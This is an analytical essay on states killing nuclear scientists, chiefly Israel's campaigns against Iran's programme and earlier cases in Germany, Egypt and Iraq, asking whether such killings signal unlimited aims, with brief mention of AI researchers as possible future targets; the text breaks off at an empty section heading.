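# Killing Scientists as a Signal of Unlimited Aims: Iran's Nuclear Programme and the Question of AI Researchers

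## Limited aims, unlimited aims and why scientists are a special target

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants, and Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. One of the plants was Fordow, an underground site where Iran ran centrifuges, the spinning machines that concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb requires. Iran had already stopped enriching uranium there once, under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it limited its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. It stored the surplus machines at another site, Natanz, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could watch them; The Iran Primer reprints the agency's confirmation. Across all its sites Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of the total, by the count of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States left the deal in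 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported early assessments that even the 2025 bombing may have set the programme back only months. A government can leave a centrifuge hall idle, trade it away, or rebuild it after an attack, but no agreement can bring back a scientist such as Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, the theoretical physicist and head of Iran's Islamic Azad University who died in the Israeli strikes.

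The political scientists Jordan and Whitlark, in *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, use the term "scientist targeting" for killing, injuring, capturing or threatening scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They have gathered nearly 100 instances from 1944 to 2025, in which at least four countries targeted scientists working on nine national programmes. Jordan and Whitlark doubt that the practice stops such programmes. Targeting can also affect what a country concludes about its enemy. If Iran's leaders infer from Tehranchi's death that no concession would satisfy the attacker, they have little reason to concede anything. The same worry extends to artificial intelligence, where strategists already discuss sabotaging a rival state's projects.

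### What a bomb programme needs

A bomb programme needs nuclear material, a weapon design that works, and people who can produce both. Iran's material is uranium, which is enriched to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactor fuel typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons use about 90 percent. Most of the enrichment work is done before uranium reaches 60 percent, so going from there to 90 percent is quick. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). American defence intelligence judged in May 2025 that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in "probably less than one week". Building the weapon itself would take longer, and American officials estimated in 2022 and 2023 that it would take between several months and about a year.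 The Amad Plan, the organised weapons project that Iran halted in 2003, aimed to build an implosion device, in which a shell of explosive squeezes the nuclear core evenly until a chain reaction can sustain itself. This requires casting and machining the core and building a detonation system. IAEA reports indicate that Iran still lacks a suitable detonation system and a viable design. Physicists and explosives engineers matter most at this stage, partly because they hold skills that documents do not fully record. The two attacking governments also described Iran differently on this point. American intelligence stated in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel's military described the scientists it had killed as people advancing a weapons programme.

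### Threats that come with a promise

A state has limited aims when the other side can satisfy them, after which the attacks stop. Its aims are unlimited when no concession can satisfy them, as when it means to end a government. Another unlimited aim is permanent denial, which means keeping a rival from ever having a capability, whatever the rival agrees to. "Iran must never have a bomb" is a limited aim if the speaker would accept a verified Iranian undertaking not to build one, but it is permanent denial if the speaker would accept no undertaking at all.

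Governments cannot observe each other's aims directly, so they infer them from each other's acts. An act used this way is a signal, even if the actor did not mean to convey its aims. If Israel kills a scientist purely as sabotage, Iran can still draw conclusions about Israel's aims from the killing.

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained why aims matter so much for bargaining in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He distinguished brute force, which means taking or destroying something regardless of the enemy's wishes, from coercion, which means using threats or limited harm to make the enemy choose to change course. The two can look identical from outside, but they differ in purpose. In Schelling's example, hunting down the Comanche to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion.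 Similarly, an attacker who kills a physicist to strip his skills from a programme is using brute force, and one who kills him so that his colleagues resign or his government negotiates is using coercion.

Schelling added that the same attack can affect civilians and their government differently, a point that fits scientists unusually well. The German bombs of 1940 were pure violence to Londoners but a cause of inefficiency to Churchill, who was not going to yield over a few casualties. A car bomb in Tehran may likewise be a threat to the physicist in the next office and a staffing problem for the government.

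Coercion also requires assurance, which strategists tend to neglect. An assurance is the promise that harm will stop if the rival complies. In *The Art of Commitment*, the chapter that follows, Schelling wrote, "Any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances." The threat "One more step and I shoot" works only on a man who believes that he will live if he stands still. Certain death may stun him, but it gives him no reason to comply. It is harder to make a rival undo something already under way, such as an enrichment programme, because the threatener usually has to start hurting the rival first and then persuade him that one concession will not bring a demand for another. Schelling concluded that the attacker must be able to stop or reverse the harm once the enemy complies, or the enemy has no inducement to do so.

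The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) builds a theory on that second half in *The Art of Coercion*. He argues that the steps a coercer takes to make its threats believable undermine its promise of restraint. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, provides some experimental support. They asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a confrontation with China. Respondents found China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible when it was more powerful, and they found its assurances more credible when it had a record of restraint. Americans imagining a crisis differ from Iranian leaders living through one, but the result is in the direction Pauly's theory predicts.

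Pauly also separates two reasons for defiance that the word "unlimited" can blur. A government may refuse because the demand is too large to meet, as when the attacker wants that government gone. Or it may refuse a demand it could live with because it expects punishment either way, as Iraq did in the 1990s. Pauly's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, describes Saddam Hussein telling his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Given that choice, he saw no reason to keep the inspectors. Theorists call the broader difficulty a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but it fails because one or both doubt that the other will keep it.

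### The claim in five steps

The claim that killing scientists signals unlimited aims can be set out as an argument:

1. Killing is irreversible.
2. The attacker kills the scientist for what he knows, and a state cannot surrender knowledge.
3. So nothing the state could have conceded would have spared him.
4. So the attacker wants permanent denial.
5. So bargaining with the attacker is pointless.

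The argument deserves to be taken seriously because inspectors cannot check what a weapons physicist knows, even after he retires. Under the 2015 deal, Iran got rid of 98 percent of its uranium stockpile and removed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium, and inspectors could check all of this. The day after the opening strikes of June 2025, Israel's military (IDF, 2025) called the nine scientists and experts it had killed "significant knowledge centers" with decades of accumulated experience. Taken at face value, that description means they were killed for what they knew.

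An outside observer could also infer an attacker's aims from how rarely a prudent state would kill scientists. Tobey (2020) concluded in *Overview*, a survey of such killings for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a state which kills nuclear scientists must have decided that every option short of military operations has failed and will fail. An Iranian official who agrees with Tobey will treat each killing as evidence that the attacker has given up on diplomacy. There is also no obvious limit to who might be at risk. In Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based nuclear analyst, asked "Where do you stop?" and wondered whether physics students would be next.

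Psychology may lead observers to the same conclusion whether or not it is correct. *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, summarises the political scientist Max Abrahms's argument that people judge an enemy's goals by its methods, so the more extreme the violence, the more extreme they take the goals to be. Abrahms developed the idea for terrorist groups and regards the inference as a bias. If he is right, Tehran will tend to see unlimited aims behind the killings, and that perception will be weak evidence of what Israel wants.

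### The case for limited aims

The same killings are also consistent with a limited aim. A dozen deaths is a small amount of violence by the standards of war, and killing scientists would be an oddly narrow way to try to overthrow the Iranian government. Tobey points out that an attacker can deny a covert killing, so it may look less provocative than an open air strike and carry a lower risk of retaliation. This argument is weaker for June 2025, when Israel killed scientists and bombed facilities in the same operation.

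Although dead scientists cannot comply with a demand, their surviving colleagues can. An Israeli ambassador told reporters, in the same Arab News story, that people whom Iran asks to join a future weapons programme "will think twice about it". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the targeted nuclear scientists in the 12 day war* likewise predicts that Iranians who choose to work on nuclear weapons will face greater personal risk. Scientists can avoid a threat aimed at people who choose weapons work by choosing other work. Such a threat also meets Schelling's rule, which requires only that the attacker be able to stop *or* reverse the harm. An attacker can stop a campaign of killings even though no one can reverse the deaths. Many wars end in settlements despite the soldiers killed in them. The irreversibility in step 1, though real, therefore proves much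 less than it seems to.

Tobey argues that killing scientists can at most delay a weapons programme, because such programmes involve hundreds of key people. An attacker who knows this expects to gain only months or years, which are useful if negotiators might reach terms in that time. Killing scientists is therefore odd evidence that the attacker aims to deny the other state a weapon permanently. But an attacker can repeat the killings, and a state that kills each new generation of specialists is pursuing permanent denial. An observer cannot tell from one round of killings which aim the attacker has.

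Much of the disagreement is about step 2, and about whether the attacker killed a man for what he knew or for what he was doing. A government can remove the reason for killing people over current work by closing a weapons project and letting inspectors interview its staff, but it cannot make them forget. The Israeli statement of June 2025 fits both possibilities, because alongside the phrase about knowledge the IDF wrote that the dead had played a central part in progress toward nuclear weapons. The difference also affects deterrence, because a warning to stay away from weapons work deters only scientists who believe that staying away would save them. It would not deter a physicist who thinks his past experience has already made him a target.

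The move from step 4 to step 5 is also loose. Pauly notes that targets of coercion often face several adversaries. Iran faces both Israel and the United States. A deal with Washington might be worth having even if Israel stays implacable, provided Washington can restrain Israel enough. How much restraint is enough depends on what Iran expects to suffer with and without the deal. Killings can also damage a negotiation without revealing anything about aims. Tobey expects them to raise hostility and to give a government a reason, or a pretext, to hide the names of its specialists from the IAEA, whose inspectors need to talk to those specialists. Hecker and Milani, in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, object that the killings remove experts whose international collaboration the world needs to deal with nuclear dangers. If talks collapse for these reasons, that shows bargaining has become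 harder, which is a much weaker claim than step 5.

### Where each step meets the record

Killing a scientist is irreversible for the victim (step 1), but whether the damage to a programme is irreversible depends on how soon colleagues can replace him, and so on how much weapons knowledge Iran actually lost. The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 is the clearest test of the idea that scientists are killed for their knowledge (step 2). Western governments regarded him as the head of the Amad Plan, which Iran had halted 17 years earlier, but he still ran a defence research body when he died. In some of the earlier cases from Germany, Egypt and Iraq, attackers made a scientist's fate depend on what he was doing or would do next, which bears on whether any concession could have spared the victims (step 3).

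The most direct test of the inference to permanent denial (step 4) came in June 2025, when Israel dropped its usual silence, claimed the killings and gave its reasons. The conclusions Iran's leaders then drew about Israeli aims test the same inference from the target's side. Two episodes test whether bargaining is pointless (step 5). Iran signed the 2015 nuclear deal after the killings of 2010 to 2012. In June 2026, four months after a new round of American and Israeli air strikes began, Tehran and Washington agreed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. An attack on AI researchers would raise the question in step 2 again, because a rival would have to judge whether the attacker objected to what the researchers knew or to what they were building.

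## Germany, Egypt and Iraq: scientists as targets from 1944 to 1990

Governments were attacking each other's weapons scientists more than sixty years before the first killings in Iran. The cases Jordan and Whitlark have gathered begin during the Second World War, when Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists. The United States and Israel have allegedly been the most active attackers, ahead of Britain and the Soviet Union. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have been people working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

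Their nearly 100 instances include captures, threats and injuries as well as deaths. In an earlier talk at the University of Notre Dame, Whitlark said she had identified 48 killings, according to the university's security centre, NDISC. She remarked that 48 is not many if the method works and a lot if it does not. The two counts cover different years, so the difference between them is not a count of survivors, but together they suggest that a large share of the targets survived. Both counts are provisional, since Jordan's curriculum vitae at Georgia Tech lists the underlying study, "Targeting the Talent", as work in progress, and covert cases are hard to classify when no government admits to them.

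### The plan against Heisenberg

In the autumn of 1942 the Allied physicists Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe feared that Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist in Germany, was working on a bomb for Hitler. Weisskopf wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, who had just taken charge of theoretical work on the American bomb, and suggested kidnapping Heisenberg in Switzerland. Tobey retells the story from Thomas Powers's book *Heisenberg's War*. Officials ignored the idea at first. Then the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark with a sketch that Heisenberg had given him, most likely of a reactor. Oppenheimer formally assured General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, that it showed no viable weapon, but Groves still decided that the Germans had a bomb programme and that he must act against it. By February 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American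 wartime intelligence agency, was planning to seize Heisenberg in Switzerland and get him out by parachute and submarine, or to kill him if the Germans were about to catch the party.

The OSS shelved the kidnapping, but in December 1944 it sent an officer, the former baseball catcher Moe Berg, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave evidence that a German bomb was nearly complete. Heisenberg gave no such evidence, and at a dinner later that week he lamented that Germany was losing the war. American interest in killing him then ended. Bethe said in 1993 that the kidnapping may have made some sense when he and Weisskopf suggested it, but none by 1944, when the Allies knew that not much was going on in Germany.

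The plan had no effect on the German programme, and Berlin would have learned little about Allied aims even if it had succeeded. Roosevelt and Churchill had publicly demanded unconditional surrender since January 1943, so Germany's leaders already knew that no partial concession would end the war.

Berg's orders are more useful on the question of whether attackers kill scientists for what they know. Berg saw no sign at the lecture that Heisenberg was close to building a bomb and let him live, so the decision depended on Heisenberg's work rather than on his knowledge of physics. But Heisenberg did not know that his life depended on this condition, so it could not influence him. In Schelling's terms the plan was brute force, even though evidence of progress towards a bomb would have changed the outcome.

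After Germany surrendered, the United States tried gentler ways to keep German scientists from working for the Soviet Union. It offered them jobs in America, reopened laboratories in Germany and handed out extra rations. In *Project Paperclip*, a declassified CIA file, an American official called the effort "almost a complete failure" and complained that nobody had stated a firm policy. Some outstanding scientists were already working in Soviet installations.

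### Egypt's German rocket engineers

Job offers worked better in Egypt. Around 1960 President Gamal Abdel Nasser hired German engineers, some of whom had worked on Hitler's missiles, to build rockets that could reach Israel. According to the news digest Daily Alert, the rocket specialists Wolfgang Pilz and Eugen Sänger had offered the project to Egypt in 1959 and later recruited 35 more Germans.

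Israel's response, which writers call Operation Damocles, began in 1962. The evidence is patchy. The historian Thomas Riegler notes in *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahlen* (2016) that researchers have only partly studied the German role in Egypt, and that several books on the Israeli campaign are journalistic. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to prevent Egypt from producing the missiles, and the Mossad then set out to scare the scientists and, if necessary, kill them.

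In September 1962 Heinz Krug, the head of a German company that bought equipment for the missile project, vanished in Munich. Ian Black and Benny Morris, whose history of Israeli intelligence Tobey follows, write that the Mossad assassinated him. A more colourful version, in which a former SS officer killed Krug on the Mossad's behalf, remains an allegation. Two parcel bombs followed in November. Black and Morris also say that the Mossad tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert who had worked on Germany's wartime V-2 rocket. The engineers themselves blamed Israeli agents, and an official of the West German Justice Ministry denied it. An American official seems to have had no doubts. In Jewish Virtual Library's *Memorandum on Israeli and UAR Nuclear Capabilities* (1963), a reprint of a document from that March, the official suggested that Israel was publicising the German help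 to Egypt partly to justify "their agent operations in Europe". (The UAR, or United Arab Republic, was Egypt's official name at the time.)

The attacks were meant to drive the engineers out of Egypt, but for a while they worked against that purpose by making West Germany look dangerous. Pilz told a television interviewer that he would not return to West Germany in the foreseeable future because the authorities had not sufficiently guaranteed his safety, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) reported in *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*. His worry was reasonable, since Krug had disappeared in Munich.

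Israel also worked through governments. Publishers Weekly's *Operation Damocles*, a review of a book by the British historian Howard, counts appeals to officials in Bonn, then the West German capital, as part of the same campaign as the letter bombs. In April 1963 a reporter told President Kennedy that Israel had unofficially asked Washington to use its influence with Bonn. Kennedy replied that the German government had already indicated its displeasure, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Remarks on Israeli Concern Over Egyptian Missile Program* (1963). West Germany could make it more attractive for scientists to come back, but its officials said they had no legal way to stop citizens from leaving to work for another government, according to JTA's *Germany Denies Helping Nasser to Develop Atomic Warheads*.

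The engineers left slowly, and for some time others replaced them. JTA's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* relayed unconfirmed reports that Bonn and other Western governments were quietly arranging high-paying jobs elsewhere. Two of about ten German scientists in the rocket programme had left, and some 120 engineers and skilled workers at an aircraft factory had given notice. Leading Germans in Cairo denied that anyone was luring them away. JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There* reported their claim that two Germans were applying for each vacancy. At first the figures supported them. JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reported that more than 120 new technicians and engineers had reached Cairo since early December 1964, more than had left.

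The larger exodus came after Bonn decided to establish diplomatic relations with Israel, which it did in 1965. At least 80 German scientists and experts went home within five months. JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* gave the reasons circulating in Cairo: the quarrel between the West German and Egyptian governments had lowered the Germans' morale, Egypt was short of hard currency for their salaries, and the German government and industry were offering money. These reasons did not include fear of attack. Pilz eventually refused to renew his contract and left Cairo secretly. His team's lawyer then confirmed, in JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them*, that no German scientist still held a senior post in the missile programme. Nasser was still trying to recruit replacements.

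Fear may well have influenced the engineers more than they would admit to reporters. But the parcel bombs came in 1962, and most of the known departures came two or three years later, after the pay and the politics had changed. On this evidence, I don't think anyone can credit the bombs with more than a share of the result.

It is also doubtful that Israel averted much danger. American intelligence expected in December 1963 that Egypt might soon deploy a few missiles able to reach Israel. It expected them to carry payloads of no more than 500 pounds, and half of them to miss their targets by more than five to ten miles. Jewish Virtual Library's *Intelligence Estimate on the UAR Missile Program* (1963) called the military value of these missiles "trifling". It also listed a shortage of competent personnel among the programme's problems, when most of the Germans were still there.

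### Iraq's foreign experts and suppliers

In the late 1970s Iraq was buying the Osirak nuclear reactor from France and had bought two nuclear laboratories from Italy. Italian officials insisted that the laboratories could not produce plutonium, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Italy denies report of Iraq A-weapons deal* (1980). *A Review of Recent Trends in International Terrorism and Nuclear Incidents Abroad* (Bass and Jenkins, 1983) dates the campaign against the Iraqi programme to April 1979, when saboteurs blew up reactor components in a warehouse near Toulon. The explosions reportedly delayed delivery by 18 months.

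Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian who, by Tobey's account, led Iraq's nuclear programme, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel room on 14 June 1980. A month later, a car struck and killed the only witness. Writers generally attribute the murder to the Mossad, but nobody has identified the killer.

Less than two months later, on 8 August, a bomb went off at SNIA-Techint, the Italian company that had helped to supply the laboratories. According to Jordan and Whitlark, the Mossad allegedly bombed both the firm and the home of one of its engineers, Mario Fiorelli, to warn Europeans involved in the Iraqi project. A group calling itself the Committee to Safeguard the Islamic Revolution claimed the attack on the firm. The name suggests a link to Iran, which was then weeks away from war with Iraq, but it may have been a cover. The same committee claimed a bombing that day at the home of a French bookseller,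 who apparently was not involved with the reactor but shared a name with a researcher who was.

During the same months, French scientists who were building reactors for export received telephone threats. Bass and Jenkins quote a caller who told one manager that trouble would follow "if you continue to make atomic weapons". Suppliers to Pakistan's nuclear programme received similar calls in 1981 and were the targets of two bombings. One caller said the director of a West German firm would die if the firm kept exporting nuclear technology to Pakistan. These were conditional threats of the kind Schelling described, and the recipients could comply by turning down an order.

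Iraq continued its nuclear programme. Three months after the bomb at SNIA-Techint, senior State Department officials Pickering and Vest were still worried enough about Italian sales to propose a protest to Rome, asking the new Italian government not to make new arrangements with Iraq (*Proposed Demarche On Italy-Iraq Nuclear Cooperation*, 1980). In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor. This was a much larger setback, and it obscures any delay that el-Meshad's death might have caused.

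The last case offers the least evidence. In 1990 a gunman killed Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer and expert in long-range artillery, outside his apartment in Brussels. The authorities ruled out robbery because he still had $20,000 in his pocket. Many people suspect the Mossad, but the motive is harder to establish than usual because Bull had reportedly advised both Iran and Iraq, which were enemies of each other as well as of Israel. Iraq invaded Kuwait later that year, and the war that followed made it impossible to see how Iraq's artillery projects would have fared without him.

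### Hired foreigners and a state's own scientists

Most of these people could quit. A German engineer in Cairo had a contract that would expire, and he could go home, where aircraft firms were hiring. A threat against him more or less implied that he would be safe if he left, because an attacker had little reason to pursue him once he had stopped building missiles. Pilz's worries show that this assurance could be weak, but leaving was still an option and he eventually took it.

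But the promise to the engineers did not extend to Nasser. Each German could meet the demand made of him without Egypt conceding anything, and the campaign offered Egypt nothing in return for stopping. Nasser could reasonably have seen it as permanent denial. The same attack can therefore signal a limited aim to the scientist and an unlimited one to the government that employs him. This matters for the argument that no concession by the state would have spared the victim, because in Egypt the engineer could spare himself whatever the state did.

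A scientist who works for his own country may find it harder to leave, because his family and career are there and his government can obstruct him. He may still be able to refuse weapons work and stay in civilian research. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, says that he and his colleagues did this because they did not trust Saddam Hussein with a nuclear weapon, and that they changed their minds after Israel bombed the reactor in 1981. His account, in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*, is one participant's recollection. If it is right, Iraqi scientists were able to refuse weapons work, and the attack persuaded them to stop refusing. Such a refusal would also have been harder for an outsider to see than a German scientist's departure from Cairo, because a physicist who turns down a bomb project may still work in the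 same building.

Heisenberg is the only target named here who was working for his own country. Krug and Kleinwächter were Germans serving Egypt, el-Meshad was an Egyptian serving Iraq, and Fiorelli and Bull were also selling their skills abroad. These cases are therefore poor evidence of what a government concludes when its own citizens are killed at home by a foreign state.

### Tobey's desperation thesis

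Tobey argued in 2012 that plots against scientists are "products of desperation", and that a state resorts to them when it perceives a threat to its existence and sees no military or diplomatic way to deal with it. His longer text, however, allows that military action may still be an option.

The part about fear holds up reasonably well. The Allies were desperate to get the bomb before Hitler. American analysts thought little of Egypt's missiles, but the official who noticed Israel's publicity campaign also thought Israel was genuinely concerned. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, reach a compatible result for attacks on nuclear programmes in general, finding that states are more likely to attack when they believe the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

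The cases give much less support to the claim that attackers have run out of alternatives. It fits Germany best, since diplomacy was irrelevant by then and the Allies could not tell how much their bombing of German laboratories had achieved. In the Egyptian case, Israel was lobbying Bonn while the attacks were going on, and diplomacy and money probably did more than the bombs to bring the engineers home. In the Iraqi case, American diplomats had been pressing Italy about its sales since July 1979, according to the Wilson Center's *Report on the Italian "nuclear supplies" to Iraq* (1979). In June 1980, the month of el-Meshad's murder, the Italian prime minister gave President Carter assurances about the sales. The precautions at Osirak included limiting Iraq to one shipment of uranium at a time and keeping French technicians on site, according to declassified papers described in The Independent's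 *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). Israel also had a military option. Time's *Attack* reports that ministers discussed a strike on the reactor in September 1980, nine months before the bombing.

Tobey could reply that Israel expected this diplomacy to fail, and the 1981 raid suggests that it did. That is a fair defence, but it weakens the thesis. Almost anyone who uses force doubts that other options will work, so a target that sees a scientist killed cannot infer that the attacker has stopped trying them.

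This history gives less reason for hope than it might, because the diplomacy around Egypt and Iraq was mostly with the countries that supplied the expertise. Israel asked West Germany to bring its engineers home, and the United States asked Italy to stop selling to Iraq. Neither request included an offer to Nasser or Saddam Hussein. The State Department did consider a deal for Egypt, in which it would approach both Nasser and Israel about limiting arms. Any American security guarantee for Israel would have depended on Israel forgoing nuclear weapons and offensive missiles, and the department's drafters doubted that Israel would agree unless Egypt made a parallel commitment.

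## The killings of 2010 to 2012 and the nuclear deal that followed

Iran is a better test of the argument than Egypt or Iraq, because the victims were Iranians employed by the government that negotiated. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and wounded a fifth. Iran agreed an interim accord with the United States and five other powers in November 2013, and the full nuclear deal in July 2015. If the killings had convinced Iran's government that no concession would help, one would not expect it to have made concessions in either agreement.

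### The five attacks

On 12 January 2010 a remote-controlled bomb on a parked motorcycle killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a physics professor at Tehran University, as he left home for work. He specialised in particle physics and quantum field theory, which are not closely related to weapons engineering. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline*, Iranian officials described him as a nuclear scientist while denying that the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran employed him.

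Two bombs went off in Tehran on the morning of 29 November. One killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer at Shahid Beheshti University. He was an expert in neutron transport, the study of how neutrons move through material, which is essential to both reactors and nuclear weapons. The head of the atomic energy organisation said that Shahriari had worked on one of the country's biggest nuclear projects, but did not name it. The other bomb wounded Shahriari's colleague Fereydoon Abbasi, who heard something hit his car, saw a motorcyclist and told his wife to get out. Of the five men, Abbasi had the clearest public link to military work. He advised the Defence Ministry, and the United Nations had sanctioned him in 2007 for involvement in nuclear or missile research.

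On 23 July 2011 two gunmen on a motorcycle shot Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer at a national security research facility. State media first identified him as a physics professor and hours later as an electronics student. A deputy minister denied that he had any part in the nuclear programme. A foreign official and a former UN inspector alleged that he was developing high-voltage switches, which a warhead needs to set off its explosives.

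The last victim, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, died on 11 January 2012, when a magnetic bomb blew up his car and also killed his driver. He was a 32-year-old chemical engineering graduate, and Iran described him as a supervisor at the Natanz enrichment plant.

The evidence against Israel is strong for all four killings, although it comes mostly from anonymous officials talking to reporters. In March 2012, TIME's *Mossad Cutting Back on Covert Operations Inside Iran, Officials Say* cited Western intelligence officials who said the Mossad had killed at least three Iranian scientists, including Ahmadi Roshan. Sources for The Forward's *Mossad Tries To Avoid Entangling Iran Jews* put the number at four or more. They insisted that Israelis had done the killing themselves, whereas TIME's officials described a cell that the Mossad had trained and equipped.

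Confessions broadcast on Iranian television have limited value as evidence. Western officials told TIME that the confession of Majid Jamali Fashi, whom Iran executed for killing Ali-Mohammadi, was genuine. But another accused man, Maziyar Ebrahimi, later told the BBC that his interrogators had tortured him into confessing, and the authorities eventually cleared him.

The evidence that Israel killed Ardeshir Hosseinpour, an authority on electromagnetism who died in January 2007, is much weaker, and too weak to support an argument about Israeli aims. Iranian media blamed fumes from a faulty gas fire. The private intelligence firm Stratfor, citing sources close to Israeli intelligence, called him a long-time Mossad target, but Mossad sources denied this. His sister later accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of killing him for refusing to work on the programme, according to The National Interest's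 *Israel Tried to 'Eliminate' Iran's Nuclear Program By Killing Scientists*. Bergman and Fassihi (2021), in *The Scientist and the A.I.-Assisted, Remote-Control Killing Machine*, count five scientists killed since 2007, a total that may include him.

### What deniability did

Israel neither confirmed nor denied responsibility for the killings. After Ahmadi Roshan's death, the United States "categorically" denied any part in the attack and condemned it. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, publicly denounced the killings but took care not to name Israel, according to David Sanger's January 2016 New York Times article *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*.

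This gave Iran a way to negotiate with one adversary while blaming another, but Iranian officials or state media publicly blamed both the United States and Israel for every attack. Three days after Ahmadi Roshan died, Iran claimed to have information tying the United States to the killing, according to Haaretz's *Western intelligence sources tell Time Magazine Israel's Mossad targeted Iranian scientist* (2012). So deniability cannot have worked by convincing Iran's leaders that America was innocent, unless they privately believed something other than what they said. More plausibly, it left the American role unproven. Iranian leaders could then press the accusation or drop it, and American diplomats could meet them without first having to defend an assassination.

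Iran may not have needed even this much cover. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran blamed both for it. In late 2012, while President Obama's aides were secretly planning an opening to Iran, American intelligence agencies were still working on a scheme to exploit an Iranian purchase of aluminium tubing for centrifuges, according to Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks*. Iran negotiated despite the sabotage, but sabotage is a lesser provocation than killing a professor in front of his family, and Iran might have been less forgiving of an American government that admitted to murder.

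Deniability also protected the coalition behind the sanctions. TIME pointed out that if Iran captured an Israeli agent, it could present itself as the victim, and a global concern about nuclear weapons could become a quarrel between two old enemies.

The Forward's sources said that the campaign was meant to persuade Iranian scientists to stay away from the nuclear programme. Israel's silence made talks between governments easier, but it weakened the assurance that scientists who stayed away would be safe, because an attacker who admits nothing cannot easily spell out what they must do. Ali-Mohammadi's colleagues would have had trouble working out which research had got him killed, or whether giving it up would have saved him.

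### What Iran did next

Iran's enrichment programme grew throughout the campaign. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* reports describe the programme a month after the first killing (2010) and just before the interim accord (2013). The weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process.

| | Early 2010 | November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant | 8,610 | 16,428 |
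| Centrifuges installed at Fordow | 0 | 2,710 |
| Total gas produced, enriched up to 5 percent | 2,065 kg | 10,357 kg |
| Total gas produced, enriched up to 20 percent | production just beginning | 410 kg |

Many of these machines stood idle. USIP's *UN Report* counts a rise in the number in use from 3,772 at Natanz to about 10,000 at the two sites. The 1,008 machines of a more advanced type at Natanz had not yet enriched anything. The 20 percent uranium caused the most alarm, because enriching to that level takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran began making it on 9 February 2010, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor. This was four weeks after Ali-Mohammadi's death, but the timing is not evidence that Iran was retaliating.

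Iran also showed restraint by converting much of its 20 percent enriched uranium gas into powder. By November 2013, only about 196 kilograms remained as gas, less than the 240 to 250 kilograms needed for one weapon after further enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*.

These figures can't show how fast the programme would have grown had nobody killed the scientists, because Stuxnet and faulty parts were slowing it during the same years. An Israeli official, citing an intelligence finding, told TIME that Iran itself estimated that sabotage had delayed its centrifuge work by two years in total. Centrifuge counts also reveal little about weapon design, the field in which Rezaeinejad allegedly worked. But the killings did not frighten Iran into stopping enrichment. The New York Times' *The Secret History of the Push to Strike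 Iran* (2019) recounts that by Obama's first term, American and Israeli officials had to accept that covert operations had not halted the programme.

In 2011 Iran promoted Abbasi, who had been wounded in the attempt on his life, to head of the Atomic Energy Organization. He held the post until 2013, and an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025. Appointing him as the public face of the programme was an obvious act of defiance, and it is very unlikely to have encouraged other scientists to leave. Iran also honoured the scientists who had been killed, and after students petitioned the authorities, it renamed the Natanz site after Ahmadi Roshan.

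The killings also appear to have provoked revenge attacks. On 13 February 2012 a motorcyclist in New Delhi stuck a magnetic bomb to an Israeli diplomatic car and wounded a diplomat's wife, and police in Tbilisi defused a second device. Indian officials blamed Iran for the New Delhi attack, and within days other governments announced that they had foiled alleged Iranian plots against Israelis in Thailand, Azerbaijan and Singapore. Riedel warned in *Israel-Iran Covert Spy Games Become More Dangerous* that the covert war was becoming harder to contain. If Iran was behind the attacks, its choice of targets suggests that it mainly blamed Israel for the killings, although its spokesmen blamed America and Israel equally.

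### How good is the evidence for the halt?

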